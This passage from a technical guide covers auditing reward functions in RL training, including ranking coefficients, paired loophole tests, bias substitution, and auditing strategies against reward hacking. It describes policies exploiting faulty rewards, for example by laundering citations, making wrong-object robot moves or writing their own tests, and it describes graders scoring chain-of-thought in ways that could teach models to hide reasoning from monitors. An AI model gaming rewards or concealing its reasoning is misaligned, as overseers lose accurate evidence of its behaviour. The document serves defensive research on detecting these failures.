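A correlation between two terms doesn't prove that they are redundant. Short answers may often be right, for example, but length and correctness are different outcomes. A better test is to change one outcome in an example, for instance by deleting the citation, and count how many terms change. Terms that conflict aren't redundant either. Abouelazm and colleagues describe progress and safety as overlapping because a car takes on risk as soon as it moves. Those terms pull in opposite directions, so the designer needs to keep both and decide how much risk to accept for a given amount of progress.

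### Scoring a reward by its rankings

Comparing one pair of examples can expose a fault but can't measure how well a reward fits people's preferences overall. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score for this, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. Someone who knows the task ranks pairs of rollouts, and the auditor ranks the same pairs by total reward. The coefficient is

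$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite ways. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means complete disagreement.

The table applies this to five invented answers to one of the company's questions. None cites a banned source. The application shows nothing when it can't parse an answer, so the person ranking the answers considers C and D equally useless, but better than a wrong answer that appears on the screen.

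| Answer | Person's rank | Original reward | Without the confidence term | Revised reward, with format gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Right, parses, confidence blank | 1st, tied | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| B. Right, parses, confidence filled in | 1st, tied | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| C. Right, doesn't parse, confidence filled in | 3rd, tied | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| D. Wrong, doesn't parse, confidence blank | 3rd, tied | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
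| E. Wrong, parses, confidence filled in | 5th | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| **Coefficient** | | **0.59** | **0.71** | **0.88** |

Five answers make ten pairs. The original reward orders six of them as the person does and reverses one, D and E. It ties A with C, which the person doesn't, and it separates two pairs that the person ties, A with B and C with D. The coefficient is therefore 5 / √(8 × 9), or 0.59. Removing the confidence term fixes two of these errors, and gating the format term turns the reversal of D and E into a tie.

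The company shouldn't necessarily aim for a coefficient of 1. The revised reward still scores C above D, although users see neither, and this difference trains the model to answer correctly even before it has mastered the format. The coefficient also depends on the examples, and these five can't test the banned-source penalty. It counts a slight preference as much as a strong one.

Two rewards can rank single outcomes identically but rank mixtures of those outcomes differently. The coefficient can detect this if the person also compares mixtures. In a driving example from Muslimani and colleagues, a safe trip earns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50, which is a sensible order. But a driver who crashes on one trip in ten averages 4, so the reward ranks this driver above a parked car. Many people would disagree, and comparing only the three single outcomes would not have revealed the disagreement.

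Muslimani and colleagues prove that multiplying the reward by a positive constant doesn't change the coefficient. Adding a potential-based shaping term doesn't change it either, as long as the rollouts start from the same distribution of situations. For the company, that condition means comparing answers to the same question.

In a test of the coefficient, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners chose between reward functions for a small simulated task. With the coefficient, their success rate at choosing a reward that trained a good policy rose by 41%, and their reported mental workload fell by a factor of 1.5. 82% of them preferred having it.

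In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) moved from choosing between finished rewards to the harder task of writing one. They asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and each participant saw 15 of those pairs. All participants saw the total reward for each clip under their current weights, and six of them also saw the coefficient. Policies trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time for participants who saw the coefficient and 20% for those who didn't. Participants with the coefficient also reported a 30% lower workload, though they changed the weights almost as often (44 times on average, compared with 50).

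The landing result is statistically significant (p = 0.042) but fragile. A mean of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.20 among five people is possible only if one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four rewards almost never did. If one more person's reward had worked as well, the group's average would have doubled. The coefficient still looks worth computing, because it takes almost no extra work once someone has ranked the examples.

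### Distances between reward functions

A *reward distance* compares two reward functions directly, without human rankings. This is difficult because two rewards can look very different and still lead to the same best policy, in which case a useful distance between them is zero. In the bicycle task, for example, one designer might give 100 points for arriving, while another gives 200 and adds potential-based shaping.

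Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, achieves this in three steps. It removes any potential-based shaping, puts both rewards on the same scale, and measures what difference remains. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two rewards after the shaping is gone, the distance is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}},$$

which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites.

EPIC's distance sets an upper limit on *regret*, the amount of true reward lost by using the policy that is best for the other reward. *STARC* (2023) introduces a family of distances with a stronger and more general guarantee. In experiments, these distances also correlated much more closely with worst-case regret than EPIC's did. EPIC ignores how the environment responds to actions, so it can count differences in reward for moves that are impossible in that environment. The STARC distances avoid this but require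 the auditor to know the environment's dynamics.

The main obstacle to using EPIC or STARC in an audit is that one of the two rewards being compared has to be the true one. Muslimani and colleagues make this objection to EPIC and a related distance, and it applies to STARC too. The company doesn't have a formula for its intended objective, since it would train on that formula if it did.

Distances are still useful for comparing two versions of a reward, such as the code before and after a rewrite. Under GRPO with one total per rollout, a simple substitute is to correlate the two versions' rewards within each group, because group normalisation already removes a shared constant and the scale. In the group of four rollouts from the company's first example, the reward without the confidence term has a correlation of 0.995 with the original, a distance of only 0.05. But if all four answers had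 been wrong, the confidence term would have supplied the whole update, and removing it would have left no update at all. An auditor should therefore check groups whose rewards are tied without the term separately, instead of averaging over all groups.

### Breaking one rule at a time

Rollouts that break a rule usually differ from the others in several ways, so a difference in score may not come from the violation. When OpenAI checked whether its rewards favored mentions of goblins, for example, it compared different outputs on the same task. In a *paired test*, the auditor avoids this problem by editing a saved rollout to break one rule and changing nothing else. If the edited version scores at least as high as the original, the reward has a loophole.

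In *HERALD*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) built such a test for search agents that cite their sources. They examined the rule that an agent may cite only passages it has retrieved. Their base reward adds up answer quality (weighted 1.15), grounding (1.05) and compliance with output constraints (0.30). It subtracts 0.80 for each invalid action, 0.55 times a suspicion score, and small amounts for tool cost and length. The suspicion score is the average of seven yes-or-no flags, such as one for citing a passage the agent never retrieved.

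They made three edits to saved rollouts:

- They deleted every search but kept the answer and citations.
- They replaced a citation with an identifier that doesn't exist.
- They replaced a citation with a real passage that the agent had not retrieved, which they call *citation laundering*.

An edit counted only if the original had not already broken the rule that the edit was meant to break, and the edit left the other checks unchanged. Of 600 questions, 593 met these conditions for all three edits. For the laundering edit, a program that did not see the reference answer proposed up to eight passages that shared words with the question and answer. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the edit didn't lower the reward.

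| Reward | Searches deleted | Invented citation | Laundered citation, first proposal | Laundered citation, highest-scoring proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base reward | 0 | 0 | 4.30 | 6.66 |
| Base plus a penalty for unretrieved citations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Base plus a penalty for each of the three violations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Base plus those three and several other penalties | 0 | 0 | 1.69 | 3.37 |

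All four rewards catch the deleted searches and the invented citations.

A reward based only on the answer fails all three tests on every question, because the edits leave the answer unchanged and a tie counts as a failure. Subtracting a penalty for searching is worse, because deleting the searches then raises the reward.

The base reward includes a flag for unretrieved citations, but the flag is one of seven in an average with a weight of 0.55, so raising it lowers the reward by only about 0.079. Swapping a citation can raise other terms by more than that, and in one saved example it increased the total reward by 0.81. Liu and colleagues closed the loophole with a separate penalty of 1.2. With a penalty half that size, the highest-scoring swap still succeeded on 3.2% of questions. When they repeated the test on saved rollouts from four models, swaps succeeded in 10.6% to 19.6% of cases under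 the base reward and never with the extra penalty.

### When penalties cancel

The broadest reward in the table has more penalties than the others, yet it leaves the loophole partly open. To see why, let $M_0$ be the change in the base reward when the auditor edits a rollout. With extra penalties of size $\lambda_j$, the change becomes

$$M = M_0 - \sum_j \lambda_j\,\big(f_j(\text{edited}) - f_j(\text{original})\big),$$

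where $f_j$ is 1 if the rollout triggers penalty $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. If the original triggers a penalty and the edit removes it, the bracket is −1 and the edited version gains $\lambda_j$.

This happened in the saved example. The swap raised the base reward by 0.81375, but the penalty for unretrieved citations turned this into a loss of 0.38625. The broad reward had also subtracted 0.8 from the original's score because its citation wasn't on the benchmark's list of supporting passages. The swap removed that penalty, so the edited version scored 0.41375 higher than the original. Among rollouts that started with this penalty, the highest-scoring swap succeeded 13.9% of the time, compared with 0.2% among the rest.

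The broad reward also penalised about a quarter of the rollouts that followed the citation rules. An auditor should therefore rerun every paired test after adding a penalty, using both clean and imperfect originals.

Closing a loophole in the reward doesn't necessarily change the policy. Liu and colleagues trained one policy on the base reward and one with the extra penalty. The penalty applied to only 18 of 58,368 training rollouts and changed the advantages in five groups. The policy trained with the penalty had citations that were 2.0 percentage points more precise, but it cited unretrieved passages no less often. Because each policy was trained only once and the penalty affected so few groups, the gain in precision could easily be due to variation between runs.

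The company can write paired tests for its own rules in an afternoon. For example, adding a banned source to a saved answer should lower the reward by exactly 1, so a test of this would catch a weight mistyped as +1.

### Paired tests for learned graders

A model that scores answers needs another kind of paired test, in which the edit should make no difference. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) take pairs of answers where people prefer one, add disturbances such as typing errors or format changes, and measure how much the model's confidence in the preferred answer falls. They report a fault only if the fall is statistically significant and larger than a margin the auditor has chosen.

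Both conditions are necessary because a large enough sample makes even a small difference statistically significant. Suppose confidence falls by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The effect size is 0.02 / 0.2 = 0.1, which is small regardless of sample size. The test statistic is the effect size times the square root of the sample size, so it is 1 with 100 pairs and 10 with 10,000.

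Zang and colleagues test ten kinds of disturbance, which makes a false alarm more likely than in a single test. If a grader has no faults and the ten tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. They therefore adjust the threshold to limit the expected proportion of false alarms among the faults they report. An auditor who tests every term against every edit needs a similar adjustment.

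### What zero violations means

A report of "no violations found" is hard to interpret without the number of cases in which the auditor could have found one. If the true rate is $q$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent cases is $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For the 593 questions in *HERALD*, the bound is 0.50%. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand would take about 3,000 cases.

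$n$ should count only cases where the fault could realistically have occurred. Suppose the company checks 10,000 saved answers and finds no banned citations, but a banned source appeared in the search results for only 40 of them. The model could hardly have cited one in the other 9,960 cases, so $n$ is 40, and the bound on how often it cites a banned source when one is available is about 7%, not 0.03%. Several rollouts on one question also tend to share the same faults, so Liu and colleagues count questions instead of rollouts.

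The bound also covers only the edits the auditor tried. When Liu and colleagues used a keyword search to propose replacement citations, the base reward failed on 4.4% of questions with one proposal and on 13.7% with the best of sixteen proposals. Reinforcement learning can try far more than sixteen variations.

The bound for a paired test limits the share of questions on which a violation would increase the reward, not how often the policy commits one. Checking ordinary rollouts measures that frequency but can easily miss a loophole. At the rate seen in training (18 in 58,368), a check of 593 independent rollouts would find no unretrieved citations about 83% of the time.

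### What each grader reads

A term can also go wrong because its grader receives the wrong text. For each term, the auditor should list the fields the grader is supposed to read and compare them with what the program sends. The auditor should check especially for reasoning text, because if a grader scores it, the policy may learn to leave out thoughts that lower the score. People who monitor the reasoning would then lose evidence of misconduct.

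In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported that they had made this mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* says that OpenAI found it by building an automated detector and scanning earlier training runs. The affected grader scored 1.5% of rollouts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, though it isn't clear whether that is 1.5% of all the model's reinforcement learning or of only one part. At Anthropic, a technical error exposed the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for three models, Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* adds that an earlier error had affected a smaller number of Opus 4.6 episodes. OpenAI found no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and its measure of how well people can monitor the model's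 reasoning stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research mostly accepts OpenAI's conclusion that substantial damage is unlikely, but points out that an effect too small to detect in the scores could still matter over so much training, for example by teaching a model not to mention a rare but worrying goal.

Comparing scores with and without the reasoning is a weak test because graders are inconsistent. Redwood Research suggests that two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree 3% of the time, which would hide a 1% effect of seeing the reasoning. An auditor can avoid this problem before training by putting a unique string in the reasoning of a test rollout and searching for it in the input to every grader.

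## Checking terms on the policy's own outputs

A term can pass every test on a fixed dataset and still fail in training, because training moves the policy towards outputs that the dataset may not contain. Suppose the trainer maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting policy $\pi_0$. The best policy is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

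Suppose the starting policy writes a certain kind of bad answer once in 1,000 attempts, and a faulty term gives that answer 1 point more than any other. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponential multiplies its odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so the best policy writes the bad answer about 96% of the time. A dataset of 500 answers from the starting policy has a 61% chance of containing none. Real training usually stops well short of this optimum, but it still makes the bad answer more common.

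### Removing one bias can strengthen another

A designer who corrects a reward on a fixed dataset runs the same risk. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) describe how removing one bias from a reward, such as a preference for long answers, sometimes leads the policy to exploit a different bias, with no gain in true reward. They call this *bias substitution*. The usual check measures how strongly the corrected reward still depends on length in a fixed dataset. If the designer calculated the correction from that dataset, the dependence there is zero by construction, so the correction can't fail the check.

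They prove that no score computed from the fixed dataset can always distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every answer in the dataset. The theorem assumes one answer per prompt, a policy that reaches the optimum in the formula above, and a dataset that stays the same whichever starting policy the designer trains.

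A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that length, stated confidence and true quality follow a joint normal distribution in the starting policy's answers, and that the reward is a weighted sum of such quantities, with a positive weight $w$ on length. Deleting the length part of the reward then changes the trained policy's average of any quantity $z$ by

$$-\frac{w}{\beta}\,\operatorname{Cov}_0(z, \text{length}),$$

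where the covariance is over the starting policy's answers. Length itself falls, because its covariance with itself is positive. The changes in confidence and quality depend on how each varies with length in those answers, which the fixed dataset needn't resemble. There are four main cases.

| In the starting policy's answers | Confidence is unrelated to length | Shorter answers are more confident |
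|---|---|---|
| Longer answers are worse | The correction works | Quality rises, but so does confidence |
| Longer answers are better | Overcorrection: quality falls | Substitution: quality falls and confidence rises |

The reward, the correction and the dataset can be identical in all four cases. The proof by Lamparth and colleagues likewise constructs four starting policies that lead to these four outcomes. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. It also doesn't cover a dataset made of the starting policy's own answers, because changing the starting policy would then change the dataset.

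An auditor can tell the outcomes apart by comparing answers from a policy trained on the original reward with answers from one trained on the corrected reward. The auditor measures true quality and every other bias of concern in both sets. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this comparison is sufficient, which follows almost directly from how they define the outcomes. The comparison rules out substitution only among the biases the auditor measured. A version that takes less compute replaces training with *best-of-N* selection, in which the policy writes several answers and the auditor examines the one with the highest reward.

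Their main experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO on a learned reward minus a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They repeated each setting four times.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
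| Accuracy on open-ended trivia | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a team that tested only those would have seen shorter answers and no damage. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage.

It is less clear how the penalty did this. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) suggests one possible explanation. All five reward models tested, including the one in this experiment, scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". A hedge therefore already lowered the reward, and the penalty lowered it further. But shorter answers may also be less accurate because they leave out useful reasoning. In that case the fall in accuracy would be a direct result of brevity, and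 only the rise in confidence would be a substitution. The penalty would need changing under either explanation.

Lamparth and colleagues also retested a published correction for length bias on five reward models. When they pooled all answers, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But when they compared answers to the same prompt on a general benchmark, four of the five corrected rewards tended to be higher for shorter answers, and in three of these the correlation was stronger than before the correction. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so an auditor should calculate correlations that way too. Pooling can mislead because answers to hard questions tend to be longer and more often wrong, even if the longer answers to any one question are better.

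None of the 30 published methods surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. True reward fell in at least one setting for five of them. Twelve others had a reported gain on the policy's outputs but no measurements of a stated list of other biases, and the remaining thirteen had no measurements of true reward on those outputs.

### Predicting failures from the starting policy

The starting policy's own answers contain the covariances that a fixed dataset lacks, so they should help predict what training will do. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, tested this on robots whose reward comes from a model that watches camera images. In one task, the robot is told to open the middle drawer of a cabinet but sometimes opens the upper one, which they call a *wrong-object failure*.

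The reward model scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but most failures were attempts that achieved little, which are easy to recognise. It scored a success above a wrong-object failure only 54% of the time.

Training on this reward raised the success rate from 17.2% to 27.4%, but it also raised wrong-object failures from 14.1% to 25.0%. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion instead raised success by 13.9 percentage points and wrong-object failures by only 1.6. Because success rose in both cases, the success rate alone would not have revealed the large increase in wrong-object failures under the first reward.

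The formula for the best policy explains the result. When optimisation is weak, the probability $p(c)$ of an outcome $c$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d \log p(c)}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathbb{E}_0[R \mid c] - \mathbb{E}_0[R].$$

Training makes an outcome more common if its average reward is above the starting policy's overall average, even if successes score higher. In the drawer task, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Both outcomes were far above average, so training made both more common and attempts that achieved little less common.

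Luo and colleagues turn this into a check with four steps:

1. Run the starting policy on the evaluation tasks.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the proposed reward.
4. Flag the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace.

The policy determines which attempts to use for comparison in the last step. In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could replace any other attempt. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a decoy cube. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy mainly replaced stacking the red cube. The relevant comparison was therefore with successful attempts. The table gives five of the nine cases studied.

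| Task and reward | Average score of wrong-object failures | Average score of the attempts they could replace | Prediction | Wrong-object failures, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, first reward model | 0.61 | 0.32 | Rise | 14% to 25% |
| Drawer, second reward model | 0.95 | 0.79 | Rise | 14% to 26% |
| Drawer, corrected reward | 0.19 | 0.27 | No rise | 14% to 16% |
| Stacking, first reward model | 0.67 | 0.55 | Rise | 20% to 69% |
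| Stacking, corrected reward | 0.01 | 0.55 | No rise | 20% to 0% |

All nine predictions held when judged against training on the simulator's own reward, and seven of them were made before training. In two other arrangements of the cubes, the check predicted no rise in wrong-object failures, and these disappeared. The check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

The corrected reward uses the same reward model but changes the images it receives. After each attempt, a program copies the state of the simulator, puts every object that the instruction didn't name back where it started, and renders the images again. Stacking the decoy then looks the same as doing nothing. In the arrangement where the robot had learned to stack the decoy under the original reward, training on the corrected reward raised success from 19% to 82%. Rendering the final scene again without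 moving anything back didn't help, so the resetting fixed the reward. A simpler rule, giving no reward whenever an unnamed object moved, failed on the drawer task because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

The drawer result also held on a physical robot. Wrong-object failures made up 8.3% of 120 attempts before training, 24.2% after training on the original reward and 10.8% after training on the corrected one.

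This evidence for the check is strong but narrow, since it comes from two simulated tasks, each with one obvious distractor. The check catches only failures that the auditor has thought to label and that the starting policy already produces. Training can also create behaviour that appears in none of the starting policy's attempts, so the auditor has to keep looking after training begins.

The question-answering company could run the same check on a single term. It would label a few hundred of its model's answers and pick out an unwanted type, such as wrong answers with a citation. It would then compare the average score of those answers on the term with the average score of the other answers to the same questions.

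### Following each term during training

During training, the company should log each term separately, along with its active rate and advantage share. The total reward can keep rising while performance on the intended goal gets worse, as happened before Verma's search agent collapsed. The log should record raw scores, because the advantages in a group average zero whatever the policy has learned.

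The company should then plot each term against a held-out metric, such as accuracy on questions kept out of training, with answers checked by people or by a stricter program than the one in the reward. It should also plot at least one unwanted behaviour, because success and wrong-object failures rose together in the drawer results.

At each checkpoint, someone should read the twenty or so rollouts that score highest on each term, plus a few random ones for comparison. Training makes high-scoring rollouts more common, so these give an early view of the behavior each term encourages. The most informative ones score high on the term and low on the held-out metric.

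Finally, the company should recalculate each term's correlation with the held-out metric using the current policy's answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it adds a term that increases the reward by 0.2 when an answer cites a source. At each checkpoint, the current policy answers the same held-out questions eight times each. For each question, the company calculates the correlation between citing a source and being correct, then averages the correlations across questions.

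| Training step | Answers that cite a source | Accuracy | Average correlation between citing and being correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 60% | +0.25 |
| 200 | 60% | 64% | +0.15 |
| 400 | 80% | 65% | 0.00 |
| 600 | 90% | 62% | −0.12 |

At first, the model cites a source mainly when its search has found something useful. By step 600, it also adds citations to made-up answers, and the few answers without a citation tend to be ones it already knew. The average of the citation term rises throughout, so training looks fine in the reward log.

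The company should start reading rollouts closely at step 400, when the correlation reaches zero, and stop the run at step 600. The fall in accuracy from 65% to 62% could be chance, but the correlation is more informative. If its standard deviation across questions is 0.4, and both scores vary on 100 questions, its standard error is 0.04, which puts the value at step 600 three standard errors below zero. The company can resume from the step 400 checkpoint, either without the term or with a stricter version that rewards only citations that support the answer.

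A sensible rule is to stop the run when the term is still rising, the held-out metric has stopped improving, and the correlation is clearly below zero. The company should also stop if the held-out metric falls by more than chance would explain, whatever the correlations are. It should write the rule down before the run, because someone who checks many terms at many checkpoints will find a few alarming numbers by chance.

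As with the confidence field, a positive correlation doesn't prove that a term helps, and a useful term can have a negative correlation for a while because of something else the policy has learned to do. A change of sign is a reason to stop and investigate, but establishing that the term is the cause requires a training run without it.

In *STAR-OPD*, Sun, Ma and Yu (2026) give a modest example of reward terms that passed this kind of check. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to read product reviews and list each product or part mentioned, the aspect under discussion, the opinion and whether it was positive. Two of the five terms had most of the weight. One rewarded matching each product or part with the right aspect, and the other penalised naming a part that the review never mentions. As each term rose during training, the matching validation metric also improved, and the two did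 not obviously diverge late in the run. The finished model named an unmentioned part in 7.22% of its entries, compared with 9.75% for a model trained only to imitate a larger one.

The metric for matching is a better test than the metric for invented parts. The latter uses almost the same formula as its reward term, so agreement between them mostly shows that the improvement extended to new reviews. The reward term for matching counts only the entries that the model listed, so a model that listed just one of six correct entries would earn the full score. The validation metric also counts missing entries and would give that model only 0.29 out of 1, so a rise in both is evidence against this shortcut. Sun and colleagues say that the plots don't rule out shortcuts. Their training method used the reward only to decide how strongly each answer should pull the model towards its teacher, which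 probably left less room to exploit a term than GRPO would.

### What the training log cannot reveal

A plot needs a held-out metric because the reward alone can't show where it is wrong. Moya, Thornley and Lin prove this in *VERIFIER ERRORS IN RLVR* (2026) for rewards that are 1 if a checker accepts an answer and 0 if it doesn't. Two worlds can have the same prompts, policy and checker even if every accepted answer is right in one and some are wrong in the other. Training depends only on which answers the checker accepts, so both worlds produce identical logs, and no monitor that uses only the logs can tell them apart. For the same reason, no method that uses only the logs can be guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct answers. Overcoming this limit requires some outside information about which answers are right.

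Their remedy is to *audit* some of the accepted answers, meaning to find out whether they are really correct, and to adjust the update accordingly. Let $g$ be the direction in parameter space that raises the acceptance rate fastest, and $h$ the direction that raises accepted errors fastest. Moving against $h$ reduces errors, but it can also reduce correct answers, because both depend on the same parameters. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of $h$ that lies along $g$ and move against the remainder,

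$$h - \frac{g \cdot h}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\, g.$$

If the step is small enough, this correction doesn't change the acceptance rate. So if the checker accepts every correct answer, any drop in the share of wrong answers it accepts means an equal rise in the share of correct answers. The argument fails if the checker also rejects some correct answers.

The test used a deliberately artificial task. The model had to convert six digits into twelve using a table of rules, but the checker checked only the last two. Every prompt included a twelve-digit hint with the last two digits right and an error among the other ten, so copying the hint always satisfied the checker. Supervised training had already taught the model to copy the hint some of the time. The results table gives averages over five runs.

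| Training | Accepted answers audited | Accepted by the checker | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | None | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO | None | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| GRPO with the projected correction | All | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with the projected correction | A quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| GRPO with the unprojected correction | All | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| GRPO with the unprojected correction | A quarter | 99.5% | 96.1% |

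Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers worked almost as well as auditing all of them, and took an average of 72 audits per run instead of 293. The projection helped early in training but made little difference to the final result. After five rounds, 85% of answers were correct with it, compared with 66% without it.

The experiment supports auditing more than it supports the projection. It was very small, with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, 320 answers per run, and one known way to cheat. An auditor of a real reward would face many kinds of error, some too rare to turn up in 72 audits.

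### Where to spend a limited number of audits

Auditing at random seems the natural choice, but GRPO reinforces some errors much more than others. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, call an answer a *hack* if it passes a cheap check and fails a stricter one. If $k$ of the $G$ answers in a group pass the cheap check and the rest earn the same lower reward, each passing answer has an advantage of

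$$\sqrt{\frac{(G-1)(G-k)}{G\,k}}.$$

In a group of 16, this is 3.75 for a lone pass, 1.68 when four pass and 0.56 when twelve pass. Auditing a lone pass takes one check and can reverse a large push towards a hack, while auditing a group with twelve passes takes twelve checks that can each reverse only a small push. Li and colleagues therefore propose auditing whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passes, until the budget runs out.

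The reward for a caught hack also matters. Suppose an ordinary failure earns 0.5 and a pass earns 3.5, and four of 16 answers pass, all by hacking. If the caught hacks earn 0.5 instead, all the rewards are equal and the group produces no update. If they earn −2.5, which is as far below a failure as a pass is above it, the advantages are reversed, and training makes the hacks less likely as strongly as it would have made them more likely.

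They tested this on programming problems where a 4-billion-parameter model could cheat by writing its own tests. About a quarter of its answers were hacks at the start. Without audits, 53% were hacks in the last ten of 40 training steps. With about a third of passing answers audited and the larger penalty, the result depended on how they chose the answers:

- Choosing single answers at random left 46% to 56% hacks.
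- Choosing whole groups at random left 36% to 52%.
- Starting with the groups that had the fewest passes removed almost all hacks within about ten steps, in all three runs. It also needed only about half as many audits, because the budget was a share of the passing answers and there were fewer of those once the hacks disappeared.

The last two methods didn't differ detectably in accuracy on new problems, but hacks made up about half or more of one model's answers to those problems and at most 0.3% of the other's. Plotting accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference.

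Li and colleagues could also usually predict before training whether hacking would persist or nearly vanish. They added up the advantages that hacks would receive under each auditing plan, using about 1,000 prompts at the starting checkpoint. The sign of this total predicted the outcome correctly in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had registered a prediction in advance. They didn't compare this method with a simpler predictor. The size of the total was less useful than its sign, because one auditing rule improved the total but did worse in training.

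Auditing 10% of passing answers wasn't enough, as hacks still made up 40% and 45% of answers in two runs. Auditing 20% reduced them to below 0.3%. The evidence comes from two programming and arithmetic environments, models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, and only 40 steps of training. The stricter check was also easy to run and assumed to be reliable, but many real goals have no such check.

Choosing groups with few passes works well for audits that correct the training, but it gives a biased estimate of how common hacks are. In the first five steps, 55% to 63% of the answers audited this way were hacks, compared with 44% to 46% when the groups were random. A team that uses this rule should reserve some audits for a random sample and use only that sample for the held-out plot.

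## Removing a term and measuring the difference

To test whether a suspect term is causing the problem, a team can run an *ablation*, which means removing the term, retraining from the same starting model on the same data, and comparing the two policies on the held-out metric. This measures whether the term tracks the objective over the range from its current weight to zero.

The result holds for the weight, other terms, algorithm, and length of training used in the test. It doesn't show whether another weight would work better. The test also can't assess a term that never fires, such as the question-answering company's banned-source penalty, because any difference between the two runs is then due to chance.

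### How many runs it takes

Removing each of five terms in turn takes six runs, one with the full reward and five with a term missing, or 18 runs with three random seeds each. Trying every subset of the terms takes 2⁵ = 32 runs, or 96 with three seeds. The smallest *ReFIne* model took two days per run. At that rate, 18 runs would take 36 days one after another on the same hardware.

The seeds are hard to do without. If repeat runs of one reward have a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two averages of $n$ runs has a standard error of

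$$s\sqrt{2/n}.$$

Suppose the standard deviation between runs, $s$, is 2 percentage points. With one run of each reward, the standard error of the difference is 2.8 points, so a real loss of 3 points is hard to distinguish from chance. Three runs of each reduce the standard error to 1.6 points, and eight reduce it to 1.

All five comparisons also use the same full-reward runs. If a team trains with the full reward only once and that run happens to score 3 points too high, every term looks 3 points more useful than it is. Extra full-reward seeds are therefore an efficient use of compute, since going from three to six adds only three runs and reduces the standard error of all five comparisons by 13%.

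Training on many subsets of the terms can give more precise estimates from fewer runs. Suppose the team always keeps the correctness term and trains once on each of the 16 combinations of the other four. Each side term is then present in eight runs and absent in eight, so the standard error of its average effect is 1 point, compared with 1.6 points from 18 runs of the usual design. However, this average includes rewards with most of their side terms missing, which the team may never want to use.

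The test set also adds noise. One version of Verma's search agent scored 66.7% on about 36 questions from a trivia benchmark and 55.6% on 500. For an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 8 points with 36 questions and 2 points with 500. Enlarging the test set takes much less compute than another training run, so a team should do that first.

### Two terms that cover for each other

Removing terms one at a time can make two useful terms both look useless. Suppose a company's model often runs out of time because it searches too much, so the company adds one penalty for the number of searches and another for repeated searches. If either penalty alone is enough to fix the problem, removing just one will make little difference.

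| Penalties in the reward | Right answers within the time limit |
|---|---|
| Both | 70% |
| Number of searches only | 70% |
| Repeated searches only | 69% |
| Neither | 58% |

Removing either penalty alone lowers the score by at most 1 point, because the other still discourages most of the wasted searches. A team that dropped both on this evidence would lose 12 points. It should instead drop one, retrain, and use the shorter reward as the baseline for the next removal.

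Five terms form ten pairs, so testing every pair would take ten more runs. The team can test only the pairs whose scores rise and fall together within groups of rollouts. Even if a removal leaves the metric unchanged, the shorter reward may not be a simplification in the strict sense that Skalse and colleagues define. Their definition concerns every policy, while the test compares only the two that training produced.

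### A useful term with the wrong weight

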